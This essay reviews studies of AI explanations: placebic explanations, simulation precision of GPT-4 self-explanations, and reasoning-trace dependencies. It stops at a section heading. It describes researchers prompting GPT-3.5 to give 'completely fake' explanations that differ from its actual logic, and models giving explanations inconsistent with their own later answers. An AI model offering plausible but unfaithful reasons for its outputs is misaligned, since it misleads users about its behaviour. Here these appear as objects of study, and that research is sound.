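A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people about to use a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

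Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad, but the app recommended one for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations; ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account"; and ten saw what the researchers call real explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and nutritional values and included the system's level of certainty.

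| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading text that contained no information about how it worked. With ten people per group, the difference between eight and six means very little, but the gap between two and eight is harder to dismiss. Eiband and colleagues treat their results as descriptive and suggest comparing new explanations with placebic ones, as well as with no explanation, because the mere presence of a text might improve ratings.

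Two details complicate the comparison. The app was a mock-up, so the "real" explanations were informative-sounding descriptions of an algorithm that did not exist, and nobody could have rated their faithfulness. The placebic text about lunch also told users that following the recommendation would give them the best result. That is a poor explanation, but as a claim about the salad it may have persuaded some people on its own.

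### Chess puzzles and pensions

Unlike the app study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested what people had learned. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, solved up to 10 practice chess puzzles with help from an AI agent and then 5 test puzzles without it. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an informative ("actionable") one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

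The score for each puzzle was

score = 1/√(number of moves × number of seconds)

so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest. Test scores averaged 0.110 without explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.129 with informative ones. For a puzzle solved in two moves, these correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds. The informative explanations beat the placebic ones by a statistically significant margin, but not the absence of explanations.

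This result is less reliable than it looks. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than 10 mistakes. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and the researchers appear to have treated each attempt as an independent observation.

Of the 96 people who answered the survey, 29 had received no explanations, 32 had received placebic ones and 35 had received informative ones. They rated their satisfaction with the practice section, their satisfaction with the agent, and how much the agent's explanations had helped. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups, contrary to the researchers' prediction that any coherent explanation would please users more than none. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the interface affected the ratings, because the rest of the screen blurred for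 a moment whenever the agent explained something, while people without explanations could carry on playing.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the same team repeated the experiment with a less familiar task and a less intrusive screen. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing a US Social Security pension to get the most money over their lives. For one case, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative version was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase their monthly payments, a principle participants could reuse.

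Each group had 63 participants. In the test, the average error was 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 years with placebic ones and 2.52 years with informative ones. The difference between the placebic and informative groups was statistically significant. The researchers also showed that the placebic and no-explanation groups performed about equally, so the empty explanations had taught people nothing measurable. Satisfaction with the practice section was again no higher with placebic explanations than with none. Neither of these larger studies found the placebo effect on ratings that Eiband and colleagues reported, though they measured satisfaction and helpfulness instead of trust.

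### Insensitive ratings or too few people?

In both studies, people learned more from informative explanations than from empty ones, yet did not rate them significantly higher. The researchers take this to mean that satisfaction ratings cannot be used to distinguish good explanations from empty ones. But the lack of a significant difference could also mean that the studies were too small to detect one.

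The chess study is too small to settle this. With groups of 32 and 35 people, the 95% interval for the difference in ratings extends about half a standard deviation to either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed even a moderate preference for informative explanations. Shymanski and colleagues found no difference and conclude that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, but they did not test for equality.

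An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some limit, here half a point on the seven-point scale. In the pension study, the data ruled out a difference larger than that. The published test results also imply the sizes of the differences.

| What people rated | Advantage of informative over placebic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.05 points | −0.47 to 0.58 |
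| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.33 points | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Explanatory power | 0.44 points | −0.07 to 0.96 |

Only satisfaction with the agent passed the test, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). The test corresponds to a 90% interval, which is narrower than the one in the table and stays within half a point. Two of the three statements behind this rating were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, so it is unsurprising that a pleasant assistant is equally enjoyable whether or not it is useful.

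The statements on explanatory power, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better," come much closer to measuring understanding. Informative explanations had their largest advantage over placebic ones on these statements, but the study could neither confirm nor rule out a real difference. So the claim that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying holds for enjoyment of the agent, but remains unsettled for the ratings that researchers would use as evidence of understanding.

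The advantage in explanatory power, if real, is about 0.3 standard deviations, and the difference in test errors is roughly 0.7. Ratings might therefore vary with an explanation's content but still understate how much difference that content makes. However, the intervals around both figures are wide enough to overlap.

Ratings in the pension study did follow how well each person had done. People with smaller test errors gave higher ratings to the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and to the explanations' power (−0.32), but not to the agent (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues see this as a further reason to distrust the ratings, which seemed to depend more on people's success than on the explanations they had received. This is a fair objection to using the ratings to judge explanations, but two of the three measured what the individual had learned better than most of the ratings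 in the heatmap experiment did. Participants had just seen their error after every test answer, so rating a statement such as "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" came close to reporting that error. People who never find out whether they were right could not use this information.

The question of power also arises in a newer experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). It used a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity consumption, and had LLMs turn the program's SHAP values into short explanations. The placebo was an explanation written for a different week, so it was misleading as well as uninformative. A careful reader could have caught the mismatch, because the correct SHAP values were also available. The readers were also LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which estimated how far off each forecast was and rated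 their confidence from 1 to 5.

The LLMs were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one from the wrong week. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text raised confidence regardless of its content. But the rise with the wrong week's text was less than a tenth of a point and fell just short of significance, so it is only weak evidence of a placebo effect. The results also come from LLMs, so they aren't evidence about people, and the LLMs rated their confidence in their own answers, not the explanations.

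### LLM explanations seen alone and side by side

Experiments in which people read LLM-written texts have mostly measured trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last and then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw explanations written by ChatGPT. To make these unrelated to the predictions, the researchers told ChatGPT that a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had been the most important one. Participants who read the explanations followed the AI less often and were more critical of its performance, but said they trusted it more. However, only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The experiment also had no group that received faithful explanations, so it cannot show whether those would have been rated higher.

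Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, directly compared supposedly genuine explanations with fake ones. They asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters getting help with headlines. GPT-3.5 wrote the headlines for a short piece of text. In one version it gave the headline and then its reasons. In another it was told to follow the headline with a "completely fake explanation" that differed from its actual logic. Other versions had no explanation, or only a statement that the assistant had thought deeply.

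Participants first saw 11 kinds of response one at a time and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each made sense, that it helped them decide, and that they trusted the assistant. Most people agreed with all three statements for every kind of response, and the differences between kinds were not significant (for trust, p = 0.60). The same participants then saw responses together in three smaller groups and ranked those within each group by trustworthiness. These rankings showed clear differences, with people placing responses with explanations above the one that only claimed deep thought, and fake explanations below genuine ones.

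Sharma and colleagues infer that people can identify misleading explanations when they have something to compare them with, but are poor at it otherwise. The result for isolated ratings fits the derivation, but the ranking result is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the genuine explanations were faithful, as the researchers acknowledge. Both kinds of explanation came after the headline, so neither can have influenced it. GPT-3.5 may have had no better access to its "actual logic" when giving a genuine explanation than when giving a misleading one.

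An LLM told to invent a reason may produce one that is odd as well as fake. For one set of fake explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 unrelated articles and told it to refer to them. Participants said afterwards that irrelevant information made responses less trustworthy, so they may have been ranking the texts by how sensible they were. Each response also had its own headline, and some headlines may have been better than others.

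### What a comparison adds

Even so, the same people gave similar ratings and then quite different rankings to the same responses, so the way of asking clearly mattered.

Part of the reason is that rating scales are coarse. Suppose every participant values the genuine explanation at 4.2 and the fake one at 4.0. On a scale of whole numbers, they will rate both 4, and the average ratings will be identical. If they have to rank the two, they will all put the genuine one first. A ranking can reveal a small but widely shared preference that ratings miss, but it doesn't measure the preference's size. Someone who saw only the rankings might think participants distrusted the fake explanations, which they had rated about 4 out of 5.

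Comparisons also remove differences in how people use the scale. If person i's rating of text j is

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ + qⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the person's general generosity, qⱼ is how good the text seems to people on average, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, then subtracting one text's rating from another's for the same person removes aᵢ. The heatmap and placebo experiments could not do this, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the variation in aᵢ made their differences harder to detect. It matters less for the headline study, where everyone rated every kind.

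Finally, a second text can provide information. A recruiter who reads only "too little experience" may not think about postcodes. If she also reads "the applicant's postcode is on a list", she learns that there is another possible reason and that at least one of the texts leaves something out, but not which one. With no evidence about the model, she will probably choose the reason that makes more sense, which in this case is the wrong one. The derivation applies to rankings as well as ratings.

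People in the earlier rescue-team study also did not reliably reject the faulty explanation when they saw two at once. Sharma and colleagues note that people who use an LLM usually see one answer at a time, so isolated ratings are closer to what they would think in practice.

### Flaws that readers can see

When people rate an LLM's text on its own, their ratings do fall if the flaw is in the text itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one item each, consisting of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. For the rest, the researchers introduced one error into sound reasoning by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction, or inserting a detail that was not in the picture or description. Two human checkers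 confirmed the intended error in about 96% of cases.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
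| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained contradictions or invented details, even though these readers saw no sound version for comparison. This goes against the idea that people trust all LLM responses equally when they see them alone. The difference may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the survey had just asked everyone whether there was an error. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who did not gave 3.12, nearly the same as for sound reasoning. The most natural reading is that noticing the error lowered trust, but the comparison does not prove this because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

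Park and colleagues varied how sound the reasoning was, not whether it described what had caused the verdict. Readers could find a contradiction from the text alone. Of the errors in the study, missing steps were the most similar to the screening model's omission of the postcode, and they had the smallest effect on trust (0.37 points). Even missing steps were easier to detect than the omitted postcode, because a reader could compare the reasoning with the picture and notice a gap. The researchers also varied the wording from hesitant to confident. People noticed errors less often when the wording was confident than when it was neutral (40.5% compared with 47.0%), but their average trust was 2.70 in both cases.

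Earlier experiments with other kinds of explanation also found that visibly strange ones lower ratings. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. These participants were judging the system by how plausible its explanations were. If a model relied on strange features, a faithful explanation of it would presumably have lowered their estimates just as much.

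*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a more mixed result. The study paired classifiers of very different accuracy with high-fidelity explanations, random explanations or none. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, random explanations significantly lowered people's stated trust, but high-fidelity explanations did not raise it above the level with no explanation. For a classifier with only 3% accuracy, the type of explanation had no detectable effect, probably because people already trusted it so little.

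## Prediction tests: ratings against what readers can infer about the model

A recruiter who understands a screening model should be able to predict what it will do with the next application. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict a model's outputs and scoring their predictions against the actual outputs, as Baer and colleagues did in their heatmap experiment. Because every prediction has a right answer, researchers can check whether people who rate explanations highly also predict well. However, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) doubt that success on prediction tasks carries over to real decisions.

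### Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and leakage

Forward simulation is flawed if participants see an explanation of the decision they have to predict, because the explanation can give away the answer. Researchers call this leakage. For example, "too little experience" can only explain a rejection, so a recruiter who reads it will correctly predict a rejection without learning anything else about the model. LIME, a common kind of feature attribution, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input, and its display can even include the predicted output.

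*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided leakage by testing people on cases whose explanations they had not seen. Participants first studied 16 of a model's decisions without explanations and predicted its decisions on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted its decisions on the new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, though a second look at the examples could also have helped.

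They also used a version of counterfactual simulation that is easier to run on a large scale than Doshi-Velez and Kim's, in which participants devise a change to the input themselves. In the easier version, participants see the original input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an input the researchers have altered. For example, a recruiter might read an explanation of why the model rejected an applicant, then predict what it would do if only the postcode were different. Later researchers have applied this version to LLMs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare self-explanations with feature attributions put into words.

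Participants can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. They can work out the right answer themselves if the model is usually right, or guess that the output will stay the same if small changes to the input rarely affect it. Hase and Bansal therefore selected cases so that the model was right on half of them, and altered inputs so that the output changed about half the time.

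### Ratings and predictions with older explanation methods

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions from 39 usable tests. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw four kinds of explanation. Anchor explanations give a condition under which the prediction almost always stays the same, prototypes show a similar known case, and decision-boundary explanations list edits that would reverse the prediction. Composite explanations combine LIME with these three.

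The students also rated how well each explanation showed them the reasons for the model's output, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings and the percentage-point change in students' correct predictions after they saw explanations.

| Method | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change | Income: rating | Income: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
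| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

The composite had the second-highest rating on both datasets, but on the income data it hardly changed students' predictions. LIME had the highest rating on both and clearly helped only with income. The 95% intervals for the changes extend 9 to 13 points on either side, however, so most of the order in the table could be luck. Only LIME's improvement on the income data was statistically significant. (When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, prototypes also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. That makes two significant results among twenty overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.)

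Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the altered case correctly. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the chance of a correct prediction changed by an estimated −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 on the income data. They found no evidence that ratings predict correctness, but add that they have not shown that there is no link.

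The upper ends of those intervals are large enough to matter. If each extra rating point added 5 percentage points, an explanation rated 6 would go with about 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3, a larger difference than any explanation method produced. The data are therefore compatible with a useful relationship between ratings and understanding as well as with none, though people often cite this experiment as showing that the two are unrelated.

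### Felt understanding before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who had read AI explanations. Participants imagined lending money through an online platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with cells coloured by their SHAP values. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised.

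Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also understood how features interact.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
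| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three loans. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66.

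People lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after seeing their test results. The online group still rated its understanding at 4.63 after making eight predictions and getting about a third of them right. Its rating fell by a full point when the software showed the correct answers. So people could not tell from making the predictions how badly they were doing. This fits the pension study, in which participants saw their error after every answer and their ratings followed their performance.

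The size of the final drop is harder to interpret. Chromik and colleagues had no control group, and a disappointing score on any test might make people more modest. The test was also strict, because a prediction only one range off counted as wrong. On average, participants were 1.1 to 1.2 ranges off, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something. The explanations raised felt understanding in the online group from 4.33 to 4.75, but no one took the test without explanations, so the study cannot show whether they improved the group's predictions.

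*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a model that predicts income. One group received all the explanations in a report, and the other chose questions in a chat window and saw the answers one by one. The chat group predicted the model's decisions better in the final test (p = 0.004), but the groups' ratings of their own understanding and confidence did not differ significantly. With 53 and 54 people in the groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

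Mindlin and colleagues also compared the best and worst predictors in the chat group. The best predictors asked far more often what would happen if a single attribute changed. Yet both sets of people rated the answers to that question as the least useful of all. A designer who relied on those ratings might have removed the feature that good predictors used most. (Asking the question may not have caused the better predictions, since more diligent people may simply ask more. Of the 200 people recruited, the analysis also left out some who had justified their answers by an irrelevant attribute, and these may have been the people who understood least.)

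### Pork in Casablanca

Self-explanations need a different test from heatmaps, because a few sentences can imply answers to many other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that bacon is pork, which people do not commonly eat in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. A reader will expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when Chen and colleagues asked, GPT-4 answered no.

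The explanation is coherent, and its statements about Morocco and bacon are true. It still gives readers a wrong idea of how GPT-4 will answer a closely related question. Chen and colleagues turn this kind of mismatch into a score, simulation precision:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C* is a set of altered questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. For each question x′ in C*, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of inferences that are correct. If readers can infer answers to five questions about pork in Morocco and GPT-4 gives the inferred answer to four, the precision is 80%.

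An LLM writes the altered questions. Human annotators judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and the researchers exclude the questions where it doesn't. Annotators may use common knowledge to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer that pigs can use them, since pigs are omnivores. Even with these instructions, annotators agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

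Chen and colleagues measured precision on general-knowledge questions and on a task where the model chooses the better of two replies to an online post. For the second task, they used GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

| Model and order | General knowledge | Choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, explanation first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
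| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's. It made little difference whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer, although only an earlier explanation could have influenced the answer.

A precision of about 80% includes answers that readers could have predicted without the explanation. Readers can get about half of all yes-or-no answers right by tossing a coin, and they may do better by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer.

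The score also depends on which alterations the researchers try, so an explanation can score high even if it omits the deciding factor. Suppose the screening model that decides by postcode alone gives "too little experience" as the reason for one rejection. If the researchers make ten altered applications that change only the applicant's hobbies, the explanation implies ten rejections, the model rejects all ten, and precision is 100%. If they instead change only the postcode, to one the model accepts, the explanation still implies ten rejections but the model accepts all ten, and precision is 0%. With eight hobby changes and two postcode changes, precision is 80%, about the same as GPT-4's.

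Other altered questions test something besides the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which is not in the explanation.

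### Are plausible explanations more precise?

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. They had four explanations for each question, one from each system in the table. For each question, they correlated the four plausibility ratings with the four precision scores, then averaged the correlations across all questions.

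The average Pearson correlation was +0.012, and the average rank correlation was +0.021. Different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at +0.388 and +0.376. Chen and colleagues infer that noise in the ratings cannot explain the near-zero averages, and that explanations people find plausible do not give them a more accurate picture of the model.

This is the most direct test so far of whether people's ratings of LLM explanations track what those explanations let readers predict. However, each correlation covers only four explanations, all from two capable models answering the same question. The four probably differed little in their ratings or in how much they let readers predict, and correlations are weaker when the things compared vary little. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it correlates much less with success among professionals, because nearly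 all of them are tall.

A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. If two measures correlate at R in a wide range of cases, and the researchers look at a subset where one measure varies only u times as much, they should expect to see

r = uR/√(1 − R² + u²R²)

provided the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. With R = 0.5 and u = 0.25, r is only 0.14.

Chance variation in the precision scores reduces the correlation further. Chen and colleagues generated ten altered questions per explanation, and readers could infer an answer to just under 59% of them, so a typical score covers about six questions. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, a score from six questions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while the average precisions of the four systems differ by at most 7 points. Much of the variation within each set of four may have been chance, which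 no rating could have predicted. The agreement between raters shows that the plausibility ratings were not all noise, but it doesn't show that the precision scores were stable.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had models explain the answer they had *not* chosen, on questions they had originally answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Those explanations argued for wrong answers, so many would presumably have looked poor to raters too. If the study had included them in its correlations, the wider range would probably have produced some correlation between plausibility and precision.

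The near-zero correlation is therefore good evidence about a narrow question. Raters who compare several competent explanations of one answer seem unable to pick the one that best predicts the model's behavior. Someone choosing between two good models faces the same problem. The correlation does not show that ratings fail to separate competent explanations from terrible ones.

### Summaries and medical advice

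A yes-or-no answer either matches a reader's expectation or does not, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units of information and checked how many of them appeared in the model's output for a new input:

precision = units of the explanation found in the new output / all units of the explanation

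Suppose GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event, the date and a quotation. If it then summarizes another article that has all three but includes only the event and the date, precision is 2/3. For medical advice, the units counted are suggestions, which should reappear when another patient reports the same details.

Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for news summaries when GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. As a check, the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation while it wrote the new output, and precision rose to 1.00. The model could follow its explanations when given them, but often did not otherwise.

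The gap between the two tasks is partly a measurement problem. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations into units correctly 96% of the time for news but 57% for medical advice. Only 52 of the 90 altered medical questions contained every detail the explanation relied on, compared with 74 of 76 news articles. The news scores may also be high partly because the explanations were general, since almost any summary of an article mentions its key event. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that their method suits skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than knowledge-based ones.

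Annotators in this study compared the model's explanations with its outputs, so the scores measure how consistently the model followed its explanations. Because nobody predicted the outputs, the scores do not show whether a patient who read an explanation would correctly anticipate the next piece of advice.

### Which sentence in a reasoning trace mattered?

Reasoning traces allow a different kind of prediction, because researchers can edit a trace and let the model continue from there. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a trace led the model to write a later one. They used 30 traces of two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving school mathematics problems.

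To find the real dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. For a problem q, target sentence t and earlier sentence c, they say that t depends on c if

M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

where M gives the model's next sentence and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable next word, so repeated runs could not differ by chance. Another LLM rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

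Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. In each one, they read a trace up to the target sentence and chose which of four marked sentences the model had needed to write it. They also saw how the target sentence would begin if that crucial sentence were missing. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better on it, and people who expected to do well did not score higher than the others (correlation −0.09).

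Pooling participants' answers helped somewhat. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its introduction and results. The 40% figure must be correct, since 10 out of 25 is 40% and no whole number out of 25 gives 42%. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 61%, so the data cannot show whether the majority did better than chance.

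Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% of the time on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something drew people towards the wrong sentences.

One of the paper's examples shows what this could be. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it mentions the 60 metres. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted that remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

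Deletion is a doubtful standard here because it misses information that the model uses but could also get elsewhere. The distance is still in the original problem, so deleting the restatement changes nothing, even if the model normally relies on the restatement. Matton and colleagues' method had the same difficulty with facts that appear twice in a job application.

Deleting the remark may have changed only the order of the model's steps. The model might have stated the length of a sprint two sentences later and still reached the same total. Levy and colleagues measured the effect on the next sentence, not the final answer, and both models solved all of these problems correctly. Because the model always took the most probable continuation, even a tiny influence could change the next sentence when two were almost equally likely, while a larger influence might leave it unchanged.

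The low score therefore shows that readers cannot predict what happens when someone deletes a sentence from a trace. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer. To test that understanding, researchers could change a fact everywhere it appears, run the model many times, and ask readers to predict whether the final answer will change.

### Information in the text and what people take from it

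More favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which subtracts what an observer could have predicted without the explanation. Its score is

gain = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer releases have since replaced. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, and explained its answers. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases. To avoid strange alterations, they took the altered cases from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ from the original. Self-explanations improved predictions for every model, removing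 between 11% and 37% of the errors and raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor was wrong even after reading the explanation.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 count as separate families.) The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations were consistently better, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore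 doesn't require a model to report its own reasons, so a prediction gain alone doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

Five LLMs made the predictions in this study, so the gains measure how much useful information the text contains. People may not extract all of it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares people with a trained program on Hase and Bansal's forward test, using the income data. Students who had seen LIME explanations predicted 82% of the model's decisions correctly. A program trained on 16 examples predicted 94% correctly, and one trained on 100 predicted all of them. Some of the program's advantage may come from explanations that gave away the model's decisions, because the program received an explanation with each case and the students had to predict without one.

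In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of reader on GPT-4's self-explanations. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Treating the about 700 predictions in each phase as independent gives a 95% interval for the change in accuracy that runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The change could easily be zero, though Hong and Roth call it a modest improvement. The rise in confidence is much larger, but some of it may come from seeing the questions a second time.

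In the same project, explanations helped LLM judges far more than they helped people. Averaged over explanations from three models, a strong judge gained about 15 percentage points and a weaker one about 31. On questions that both answered, the LLM judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. LLM predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much people will learn from an explanation.

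The results also varied with the follow-up question. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the new question changed a single word, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% when it reversed an assumption of the original. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question, but in other cases they misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

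## Decision studies: do highly rated explanations help people judge answers?

Most people who read an AI's explanation want to know whether to act on its answer, and few will have to predict its next answer. Researchers can study how well people judge answers by giving them questions with known answers, showing them an AI's right and wrong answers, and counting how often they accept each kind.

Helping people make good decisions is a separate criterion from faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can improve decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading highlights, and a faithful one can fail to improve them. For instance, a program that diagnoses skin conditions might faithfully report that it relied on the texture in one corner of a photograph, but a patient who reads this still cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right.

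### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

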